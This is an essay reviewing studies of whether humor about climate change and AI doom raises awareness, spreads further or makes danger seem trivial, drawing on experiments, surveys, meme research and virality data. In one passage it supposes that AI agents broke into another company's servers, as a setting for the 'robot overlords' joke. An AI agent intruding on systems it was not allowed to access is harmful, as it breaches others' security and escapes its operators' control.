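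Nearly all this research used comedy by people who accept the scientific warning, but other comedians reject it. *All Scientists Forced to Retire After Realizing the Science Is Now Settled* (2025) analyzes articles from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, and argues that right-wing humor spreads climate change denial. The site jokes about climate change most when media attention to it peaks. People mocked Coxon in much the same way when his warning was circulating widely. If jokes can persuade people who weren't interested in a danger, jokes that dismiss it may persuade them too. An experiment that tests only the shoggoth meme would miss the dismissive jokes that people also see.

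### Jokes about waterfalls

*On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals* (Skurka, Eng and Oliver, 2022) tested humor that avoided mocking anyone. Its 1,507 participants were American adults with an average age of 44, and about a third were Republicans. Much of the earlier research on climate comedy had studied young adults, who tend to respond especially well to humor.

Participants watched a video lasting a little over a minute. The serious videos showed waterfalls, snowy mountains, forests and the night sky, set to uplifting music. The funny ones used the same footage, but a comic performer talked over it. In one, she played an odd documentary maker presenting a series called *Isn't Earth Wild*. In the other, she spoke for the scenery and announced, "I'm a sinkhole and I'm dangerous!" The videos ended with a description of the Earth as either awesome or hilarious, and an appeal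 to keep it that way by taking action on climate change or air pollution. A control group watched travel tips or factory footage.

People who saw a funny video were slightly more certain than the control group that climate change is happening (a standardized coefficient of .06) and thought it slightly more dangerous (.07). These differences were roughly a fifth and a quarter of a point on the seven-point scales. The funny videos didn't reliably increase support for climate policies or willingness to engage in activism or do things like recycling.

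It isn't clear that the jokes caused even these small effects. The funny videos also had beautiful footage and a closing request to protect the Earth, and the control videos had neither. Seeing a forest and reading the words "climate change" might have made viewers more concerned, whatever the performer said. The jokes weren't especially funny. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their amusement at 4.10 for the funny videos and 3.69 for the travel tips and factory footage.

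Comparing the funny and serious videos is a better test of the jokes' effect, because both used the same footage. People who saw the funny version did not rate climate change as less dangerous by any reliable margin than people who saw the serious one, but they were less supportive of climate policies and less willing to act. On activism, they scored a little over 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale.

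As with the funny gummy bear reviews, people seemed to recognize a problem without feeling they had to do something about it. But the serious climate videos may have been unusually motivating, because they were meant to inspire awe. Skurka, Eng and Oliver think awe makes people feel like a small part of something larger, which encourages them to protect it, whereas amusement doesn't push people toward any particular action. There was no version with the same footage but without jokes or stirring music, so nobody can say how much the jokes reduced people's willingness to act and how much the awe increased it.

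People's stated intentions may not predict their actions well. The researchers offered all 1,507 participants a link to learn more about protecting the environment, and only 23 clicked it.

The results by political party are more encouraging than those from the Kimmel experiment. The funny videos made Republicans more certain that climate change is happening, perhaps because nobody in them made fun of Republicans. They had no reliable effect on Democrats' certainty, which was already high. They also didn't affect Independents, who had more room to change their minds than Democrats did. The researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance and couldn't fully explain the pattern, so it may not hold up.

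We can learn very little about gallows humor from an experiment with jokes about scenery. The performer never mentioned floods, fires or anyone's death, so her jokes couldn't have made a disaster seem less serious. Skurka, Eng and Oliver suspect that they underestimated humor's power, since jokes about the subject of a message usually persuade better than unrelated ones. That may be true of most subjects, but a joke about a flooded city might also make the flood easier to accept.

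### A comedy about a comet

*Don't Look Up*, which Netflix released in December 2021, is closer to gallows humor. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy all life on Earth in about six months, but they can't get anyone to take it seriously. The president worries about the midterm elections, and the hosts of a morning television show try to keep the news light. The director, Adam McKay, meant the comet to stand for climate change. The comet fits AI doom better in some ways, because it would kill everyone at once and does no damage before it arrives.

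The climate scientist Michael Mann thought the film succeeded as serious commentary in the form of a comedy. "That's the spoonful of sugar that makes the medicine go down," he wrote, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW. He compared the film with Charlie Chaplin's satire of Hitler, which he credited with changing how people saw that threat. This is the most confident version of the claim that comedy raises awareness, and it is Mann's opinion of a film he admired.

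*Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, by Merry and Payne, reports on a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people conducted in April and May 2022. Viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes. This was true of both Republicans and Democrats, which suggests that party alone doesn't explain the link.

But people who were already worried about the climate had more reason to become absorbed in a film about scientists whom nobody listens to, so the survey can't separate the film's effect on viewers from the concern they already had. Comparing public opinion before and after the release wouldn't isolate that effect either, because concern was already rising. DW cites an American study from September 2021, three months before the release, in which 33% of respondents were alarmed about the climate, a sharp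 increase.

A randomized experiment could provide better evidence by paying some people to watch *Don't Look Up* and others to watch an unrelated comedy, then asking both groups about climate change a month later. No such experiment seems to exist. Researchers could use the same design to ask about AI, since a viewer who did not connect the film with climate change might still become more willing to believe experts who warn of extinction.

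### What the reviews conclude

*An Inconvenient Joke?* (Kaltenbacher and Drews, 2020), one of two reviews of this research, surveyed work on humor in environmental communication from several disciplines. Later researchers have interpreted its conclusions differently. Skurka, Eng and Oliver cite it as finding generally positive effects on awareness, beliefs and learning, while Sara Yeo and colleagues, in a paper on science jokes, cite it as finding a positive effect on awareness but mixed effects on perceptions, learning and behavior.

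Skurka and Cunningham (2023), in *Seeing the funny side*, concluded that environmental humor largely succeeds at changing what people notice and how they see an issue, but has less influence on behavior. People with little interest in the environment benefited most. The weaker effect on behavior fits broader research on persuasion, in which humor increased people's knowledge more than their intentions.

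The result for people with little interest is some of the best support for the awareness claim, but it needs a large qualification, since participants in an experiment watch the video because a researcher has asked them to. Outside the laboratory, a person who doesn't care about climate change has to come across the joke and decide not to scroll past it. A comedian with a large audience can reach such people, as Jon Stewart did by putting Coxon on *The Daily Show*, but a scientist who posts a homemade joke to 200 followers probably can't.

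Researchers have also struggled to write funny messages about climate change. *Engaging the dismissive* (2024) tested messages with different types of humor, with particular attention to people least supportive of action on global warming. Participants found the messages about equally amusing, so the experiment couldn't show much about the effects of greater amusement. The study also found that the link between hope and support for action depended on how concerned people already were about the climate.

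### Jokes about self-driving cars

The available experiments on jokes about AI concern a much smaller danger than extinction. For *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, Yeo, Su and colleagues showed 6,652 Americans a Twitter conversation about global warming, AI or microbiomes (communities of microbes). The conversation began with a cartoon from a fictional scientist called Dr. Jamie Devon. The researchers collected their data in September and October 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

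The AI cartoon, about two self-driving cars, was seen by 2,212 people. According to the University of Georgia's *Using humor in communication helps scientists connect, build trust*, one car approaches and starts making careful adjustments, and the other acknowledges it. There is no problem unless "the slab of meat inside" interferes with the car's AI mode.

The slab of meat is the driver, and the joke resembles a mild version of the paperclip scenario. But nobody dies in the cartoon, and a reader could easily take it as a joke about bad drivers. Imaginary users replied to the post with comments about losing jobs to AI, which was the public's main worry about AI at the time.

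Some participants saw the joke as a caption, and others saw the cars tell it themselves. A third group saw the cars recite facts about self-driving technology, and a fourth saw the facts without any humor. People found the cars telling the joke funniest and the plain facts least funny. The differences were small, and the version people saw accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how amused they were.

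People who were more amused said they would be more willing to like, retweet or share the post. This link was stronger among those who generally enjoy humor. The global warming jokes, by contrast, didn't amuse people any more than a plain post on the subject did. This doesn't show that AI is a funnier topic than the climate, because the researchers used different kinds of jokes for each. The climate cartoon relied on wordplay and satire rather than talking cars.

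In *Wit meets wisdom*, Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues used other answers from the people who had seen the AI cartoon to examine whether joking makes a scientist seem less credible. Those who were more amused found Dr. Devon more likable and were more inclined to call the conversation a legitimate source of scientific information. Each extra point of amusement on a seven-point scale went with about half a point more on both measures.

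Amusement may not have caused this, since people who liked Dr. Devon may have been readier to laugh. The researchers tried a statistical model that reversed the order, and it didn't fit, but they accept that their results are correlational. People also rated the conversation's legitimacy as a source at 3.39 out of 7 on average, below the midpoint.

Frank and colleagues were uneasy about their finding. Participants knew only Dr. Devon's title and that Devon was a scientist. If a title and a decent joke can make someone seem more legitimate, a funny person can gain influence in debates they don't understand. This could equally help an alarmist or a skeptic with a weak argument about AI doom. The researchers chose gentle satire, partly to avoid offending people, and warned that harsher satire could backfire.

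Neither paper reports whether the cartoon changed how dangerous people thought AI was, so neither tests the claim that humor trivializes the risk. The results do support the idea that amusing posts about AI spread more easily, and they offer a little reassurance to scientists who fear losing respect if they joke.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment that already has part of what a proper test would need. It examined whether writing about AI as if it were a person changes people's views of it. Some participants instead read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, which the researchers included to check whether a single reading session could produce a detectable change. These articles were all serious, but adding a second packet with the same claims and a few good jokes would turn this into an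 experiment on gallows humor.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A misleading joke about AI catastrophe could influence people for longer than one about climate change, because climate change has already done visible damage. People who watched Bob Smith's forecast had seen fires and floods on real weather programs. If his jokes made these seem trivial, the next summer's news could correct that impression. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so a person who gets the idea from a cartoon paperclip has no news footage to compare it with.

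AI was also less familiar than climate change when researchers tested jokes about it. In Yeo and colleagues' survey, people rated how well informed they were at 4.87 out of 7 for global warming and 4.24 for AI. If humor has the most effect on people who haven't paid attention to an issue, there were probably more such people for jokes about AI to reach in 2020 than for jokes about the climate. There may be fewer now that so many people use chatbots and have heard of Coxon.

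Much of the best climate comedy also depends on scientific agreement. John Oliver's crowded stage is funny because nearly all the scientists are on one side, and the Onion's conspiracy is absurd because it would have to include all of them. AI researchers have no such agreement about extinction, so a statistically representative debate about AI doom would need a stage full of people giving different probabilities. That might be a good sketch about p(doom), but it would do little to convince viewers that the danger is real. To convince them, a comedian would need another target, such as a company that keeps building something its own staff consider dangerous.

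Political party is one of the strongest predictors of what Americans think about climate change. Views on AI doom are less partisan, and Coxon's warning alarmed politicians on both sides, so a joke about AI should reach a mixed audience more easily than Kimmel's climate segment did. That may change. When the late-night hosts Fallon, Kimmel and Stewart took up the subject in the fall of 2026, they all joked about President Trump. A Republican who hears about AI doom mainly from people mocking a Republican president could reasonably take it for a Democratic cause. Jokes that don't mock either party, such as the shoggoth and the paperclips, would be less likely to have this effect.

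Finally, people already know what they're supposed to do about climate change, even if they don't do it. Skurka, Eng and Oliver could ask participants about ten personal actions, including recycling newspapers and cans, and another ten kinds of activism. Someone worried about the climate after a comedy show can take the train instead of driving. Warnings about AI rarely come with anything so simple to do, so a joke about AI doom might lead fewer people to act even if it persuaded them as well as the best climate comedy does. A comedian could help by ending the routine with one specific request, such as calling a senator about a particular bill, and researchers could then count the calls.

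## Studies of how irony and memes are read and shared

Most people who joke about AI doom post a picture or repeat a catchphrase, rather than perform a comedy routine that could end by asking the audience to call a senator. They rarely explain whether they mean it. Critics were complaining about this way of talking long before the smiley-faced shoggoth meme, and researchers have since tested parts of the complaint.

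### The case against irony

In *E Unibus Pluram* (1993), an essay about television and American fiction, the novelist David Foster Wallace argued that irony is good at exposing what is false but useless for building anything in its place. He admired the novelists of the 1960s who had used irony against official hypocrisy. By the 1990s, television had become ironic too. Commercials made fun of commercials, and viewers who got the joke could feel too clever to be fooled while they kept watching for hours every day.

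Wallace thought irony also protects the people who use it, because someone who never quite says what they mean can't be caught out, and anyone who asks what they really think looks like a prig. He quoted the essayist Lewis Hyde, who wrote that irony is useful only in emergencies and that over time it becomes "the voice of the trapped who have come to enjoy their cage".

This describes some uses of the overlords line well. If someone at a party says they welcome our new robot overlords, a guest who asks what the government should do about the robots has missed the joke, and the conversation usually moves on.

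Ten years before Wallace, the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk described a similar state of mind in *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983). Marxists say people have "false consciousness" when they support arrangements that harm them because they don't understand those arrangements. Sloterdijk called modern cynicism "enlightened false consciousness" because cynics understand their situation and go along with it anyway. They keep working at jobs whose point they doubt, and giving them more information won't help because they already understand.

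An AI executive who puts a shoggoth sticker on a laptop and then spends the day building a bigger model looks like Sloterdijk's cynic. But neither Sloterdijk nor Wallace measured the effects of irony, and it's hard to tell whether it keeps people in their jobs. Dario Amodei speaks about catastrophe without joking and still runs Anthropic. Both people who joke and people who don't could stay because of money, competition or a sincere belief that careful people should build AI first.

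Sloterdijk's remedy for cynicism was the rude, satirical laughter of Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who owned almost nothing and insulted the powerful to their faces. By this standard, the same shoggoth meme could be cynical on an executive's laptop but healthy on a protester's sign outside the building.

Konior gives a sadder reading of memes about the apocalypse in a chapter of the book *Post Memes*. In one meme, a crudely modeled head called Meme Man opens a gift that tears his face to pieces, and he responds, "Thank you." Konior thinks people make such memes partly because ordinary politics seems too small for the crises they expect, and partly because some of them would like to give up control. Meme Man's politeness resembles that in the line about welcoming our overlords, so the reading is plausible for AI memes too. It is still one scholar's interpretation of pictures, and people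 may have shared Meme Man simply because they liked how he looked.

### A way to raise the subject

Irony can also be defended as a practical way to find out whether other people want to talk about AI catastrophe. Someone who announces at lunch that AI may kill everyone risks looking hysterical. If they joke about robot overlords instead, they can notice who laughs, who looks uneasy and who asks a question. They can then drop the subject without losing anyone's respect if nobody wants to discuss it.

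People do seem to consider their reputations when they decide what to share. *Why Do Some Social Media Posts Go Viral While Others Don't?* (Mullins and Stewart, 2026) summarizes research in which 289 people rated humorous memes, some of them political. The more a meme amused people, the more willing they were to share it, but political content made them less willing and weakened the effect of humor. The researchers attribute this to people's worry about how others in their network will react to a political post. A joke may therefore reduce the risk of embarrassment without removing it. The study didn't compare ironic posts with serious ones, so it can't show how much irony protects the person sharing.

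This defense and Wallace's complaint can both be right, because they apply to different stages of a conversation. Someone who jokes about AI at lunch and says what they think over coffee has used irony as a temporary, emergency measure, while someone who has made the same joke for three years has never really raised the subject.

A speaker who avoids commitment also leaves listeners free to decide what the joke meant.

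### What Colbert's viewers heard

Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit on the comedy show *The Colbert Report* and almost never broke character. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 American students a three-minute clip in which he interviewed Amy Goodman, host of the left-leaning news program *Democracy Now!*. Colbert introduced her as a "super liberal lefty" and insisted that conservatives were right and liberals were wrong.

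Conservative and liberal students found the clip about equally funny. But the more conservative a student was, the more they tended to think Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about liberals. Students who were more liberal tended to think he was being satirical and wasn't serious. Conservatives were also more likely to believe that Colbert himself was conservative and disliked liberal ideas.

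CJR's *Opening Minds* reported that both groups thought Colbert was on their side, but the split was less clear than that suggests. After the researchers accounted for factors such as sex, age and party, students' ideology explained about 6% of the variation in whether they thought he meant what he said. The average answers to the three questions about this were all close to neutral. Students who watched the show more often were less likely to think he was sincere, so people may get better at reading a particular ironist with practice.

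Everyone in the study saw the same clip, and there was no comparison version in which Colbert said plainly what he thought, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from his irony. LaMarre and colleagues also argued that this kind of comedy drives the two sides further apart, but they didn't measure students' opinions before and after the clip. They found that students who thought Colbert approved of reporters traveling with military units tended to approve of it themselves. That could mean he influenced them, or that they assumed a comedian they liked would agree with them.

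LaMarre and colleagues recount a precedent for this finding from the 1970s. The creators of the sitcom *All in the Family* meant to ridicule its bigoted main character, Archie Bunker, but viewers who shared his opinions thought he made legitimate points.

Colbert was just as ambiguous about global warming. In 2007 he asked the news anchor Anderson Cooper what he could do about it "that will in no way inconvenience me". A viewer could hear a joke about people who won't give anything up or about activists who always ask them to. LaMarre told WNYC Studios that audiences "can cast upon him anything they wish to see".

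### Three ways to hear the overlords line

Suppose someone had posted "I, for one, welcome our new robot overlords" under the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. A skeptic could take it as mockery of people who panic about a computer bug. Someone who fears AI doom could take it as a bitter warning that the takeover has begun. A third reader, who thinks machines should replace us or can't be stopped, could take it as consent. All three might click "like", and the person who posted it would not know how many of them agreed with each other.

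If people read the overlords line as students read Colbert, it would amuse a mixed crowd, but readers would keep the opinions they started with and perhaps feel that more people shared them.

Nobody seems to have tested this, and the comparison is weak because many of the students had political loyalties that could guide their reading of Colbert, while plenty of people have no settled view of AI doom. Those people may rely more on the setting and on what they know about the speaker. Both were easy to judge when Ken Jennings used the line, but an anonymous comment provides little information about either.

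LaMarre and colleagues contrast Colbert with Jon Stewart, who laughs at himself and steps out of his jokes to comment on them. In his 2026 episode on AI, Stewart told Jacob Coxon that he was dumbstruck, and few viewers could have thought after this that he was making fun of the fear. Anyone who uses the overlords line as a warning can also add a sentence to explain that they mean it as one, though the line would then be less funny and they could no longer claim to be only joking.

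An experiment could show readers the line under the same news story, with and without the extra sentence, and ask what they think the poster believes. Researchers would first need to ask readers for their own p(doom), just as LaMarre and colleagues needed to know students' politics, because existing views may affect how people interpret the line.

### What memes do to the people who see them

Several researchers have studied the content of climate memes, which are much easier to collect than people's reactions to them. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance*, built a public dataset for comparing the positions memes take with how they frame the issue. *Memetic Micronarratives on Climate Change* examined 145 memes from the humor site 9GAG and found that many focused on the consequences of climate change, as traditional news coverage does. Maryland Today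 reports that memes from both sides of the climate debate mock efforts that seem wasted, such as companies' "greenwashing". A similar collection of AI memes could show how often people mock AI companies and how often they mock doomers, but not how the memes affect people.

Zhang and Pinto (2021) found that people who saw climate memes were more willing to take part in online civic activity about the climate, apparently because the memes made them feel empathy. The memes didn't change how risky people thought climate change was. The first experiment with Bob Smith's funny weather forecast had a similar result. But sharing or commenting online takes very little effort, and Zhang and Pinto measured only intentions, so their study provides little evidence about whether a meme would get anyone to a protest.

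In *Can political internet memes influence information selection of young adults?*, Zerback, Johann and Haas (2026) tested whether memes lead people to serious information. They ran the experiment two weeks before Switzerland voted on banning tobacco advertising aimed at young people and on changing a tax that companies pay when they raise capital. All 584 participants, aged 18 to 30, read a neutral description of the votes. Some then saw two memes about one of the issues, others saw two about things like cats, and the rest saw none.

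One of the political memes used the well-known photograph of a man who turns to stare at a passing woman while his girlfriend looks on in disgust. The man represented the Swiss government, the passing woman tobacco advertising, and the girlfriend the protection of children.

People who saw the political memes took the issue more seriously than people who saw no memes. They were more interested in it, by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and thought it more important, by 0.27 points. But when participants chose among four headlines, those who had seen the political memes were no more likely to pick the article about that issue.

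The researchers suspect that some people didn't get the joke. Participants felt less able to explain the political memes than the ones about cats (an average of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 3.79), and those who understood the political memes better were more interested in the issue. The shoggoth draws on both Lovecraft and AI jargon, so it should be even harder to understand. A person who sees it and feels stupid may become less inclined to read about AI.

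Neither of these experiments included a serious post with the same content. Two others did, and their results are less favorable to humor. In *Using Humor to Promote Social Distancing on Tiktok During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 139 people responded to either a humorous or a rational message. Those who got the humorous message liked its source more (5.55 compared with 5.10) but saw less risk (4.84 compared with 5.46). They were no more willing to engage with the message online or follow it offline. So a joke that cheers people up during a pandemic, as some COVID-19 memes did, may also leave them less wary of the disease.

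One experiment in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* tested messages about climate change on 489 participants. A satirical message left people less worried than a version without humor did (3.30 compared with 4.13) and less angry, but their attitudes toward the issue were about the same. In a similar experiment on student loan debt, satire again left people less angry, but the difference in worry could have been due to chance. If this applies to AI, a person could finish a satirical article with the same opinion about the danger but feel less disturbed by it.

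Bunquin (2025), in *Funny, Felt, Familiar*, showed science videos with more or fewer features of memes to 610 Americans aged 18 to 25. Participants found the most meme-like videos funnier on average, and those who found a video funnier tended to see less risk. The link between humor and perceived risk is only a correlation, since people who weren't worried to begin with may have been readier to laugh.

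These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Memes raised people's interest compared with no meme, and humor lowered their sense of danger or their worry compared with a serious message. A meme about AI doom may well be more effective than saying nothing and less effective than a good plain paragraph. Which comparison matters depends on whether someone who sees the meme would ever have read the paragraph.

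### Which posts people share

A joke that persuades a smaller share of its viewers than a serious warning does can still persuade as many people if enough extra people see it. Humor helps posts spread, but so do several emotions that a serious warning can arouse.

For *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2011) collected nearly 7,000 articles from the *New York Times* website over three months in 2008 and recorded which made the paper's list of most e-mailed articles. People rated a sample of the articles for the emotions they aroused. An article that aroused unusually strong anger (one standard deviation above the average) was 34% more likely than an average one to make the list. The increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while an unusually sad article was 16% less likely to make the list. These figures adjust for where the article appeared on the website and for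 how long.

Berger and Milkman also tested amusement in an experiment with 49 people, using McGraw and Warren's story about the pork company that hires a rabbi. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their willingness to share the story at 3.97, compared with 2.92 for a version in which the company hires a farmer. This shows that people can be more willing to share a funny story than a dull one. The experiment didn't include a frightening story, which would have been a better match for a serious warning about AI.

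Their explanation was that anger, awe, anxiety and amusement all cause arousal, which makes people readier to act, including by forwarding an article. Later work has weakened this explanation. An earlier experiment by Berger with 40 students had found that physical arousal made them more willing to share an article, but *Does Physiological Arousal Increase Social Transmission of Information?* repeated it with 111 students and then with 160, and found no effect either time. The *New York Times* results don't depend on the explanation, but they are 18 years old and concern people who e-mailed articles to their friends and relatives.

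Newer social media data match earlier findings about anger and amusement but not about sadness. Susannah Paletz and colleagues compared more than 20 emotions in Facebook posts. According to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, people shared posts more when they contained amusement, anger, contempt, wonder or sadness, and less when they contained happiness. Paletz summarizes in *Tracking emotions on social media to predict which posts go viral* (2023) that "jokes, cute things, amazing things are all shared more".

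*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that political messages also spread further when they used words that express moral emotion. Their later replication, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, estimated the increase at about 13% per word.

Earnest warnings of AI doom can draw on anxiety, anger and moral outrage, all of which spread well. Coxon's post had all three and received more than 100 million views. A sober, carefully qualified report arouses none of them, and a joke would probably spread further.

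Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) point out in *The Psychology of Virality* that people often dislike the most widely shared content. Jokes may have an advantage over outrage here, because outrage can spread a warning while making people sick of the subject.

The most useful figures on humor itself come from Bunquin's separate study of 1,025 TikTok videos by popular science creators. About 22% of the videos used humor. After controlling for creator, subject, length and format, the funny videos had about 30% more shares per day and 21% more comments, but no reliable advantage in views. As with the funny complaints on Facebook, humor can please viewers without reaching many more of them.

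### How many viewers a joke needs

Suppose a serious post leads a share *s* of its *A* viewers to take AI doom more seriously, and a joke does the same for a share *j* of its *B* viewers. The post influences *sA* people and the joke influences *jB*. If *j* is above zero, the joke influences more people only if its audience is more than *s*/*j* times as large as the post's.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a serious post has 100,000 viewers and changes 2% of them, or 2,000 people. The table shows how many viewers a joke would need to change more people than that.

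| Share of viewers the joke changes (*j*) | *s*/*j* | Viewers the joke needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | More than 200,000 |
| 0.5% | 4 | More than 400,000 |
| 0.1% | 20 | More than 2,000,000 |
| 0% | None | No audience is large enough |
| −0.2% | None | No audience is large enough |

*j* can be negative, as in the last row, because it is a net figure. If 0.3% of viewers become more concerned and 0.5% decide that AI doom is only a joke, *j* is −0.2%. A larger audience then does more damage, and a million viewers would cancel out everything the serious post achieved.

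No study has measured how persuasive jokes or serious posts about AI doom are per viewer, but Bunquin's figures give some idea of how their audiences compare in size. If 30% more shares meant 30% more viewers, a typical joke would have to be at least 77% as persuasive per viewer as a serious post to match its total effect. Since the funny videos had no reliable advantage in views, the threshold could be close to 100%.

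The videos in Bunquin's sample averaged about 262,000 views, but the median was only about 32,000, because a few enormous hits pulled up the average. Someone deciding whether to post a joke about paperclips can't count on a hit and should expect an audience nearer the median. Serious posts can also be hits, as Coxon's was. If *s*/*j* were 4, a joke would have needed more than 400 million viewers to match it.

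A joke's effect depends as much on who sees it as on how many people do. If the shoggoth meme circulates mainly among people who already fear AI, most of its viewers have no need to change, so *j* will be tiny however good the drawing is. If a joke reaches people who would scroll past any serious post, *s* is zero for them, and the joke is more effective with any positive *j*.

The calculation also assumes that the joke replaces the serious post. For someone with time to post both, the joke is worth adding whenever *j* is above zero, unless it makes people take the serious post less seriously. The calculation also treats greater concern as a good result, whereas a skeptic such as Hamiel would consider the people who became more concerned to have been harmed.

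The experiments don't agree on whether *j* is positive, partly because they measured different things. For Zhang and Pinto's memes, *j* would be positive if the aim was to get people talking about the climate online, but about zero if the aim was to make them see more danger. The Swiss memes made people more interested in a vote but didn't lead them to an article about it. Someone who posts the Clippy joke is more likely to get friends to bring up AI at dinner than to get them to read Bostrom.
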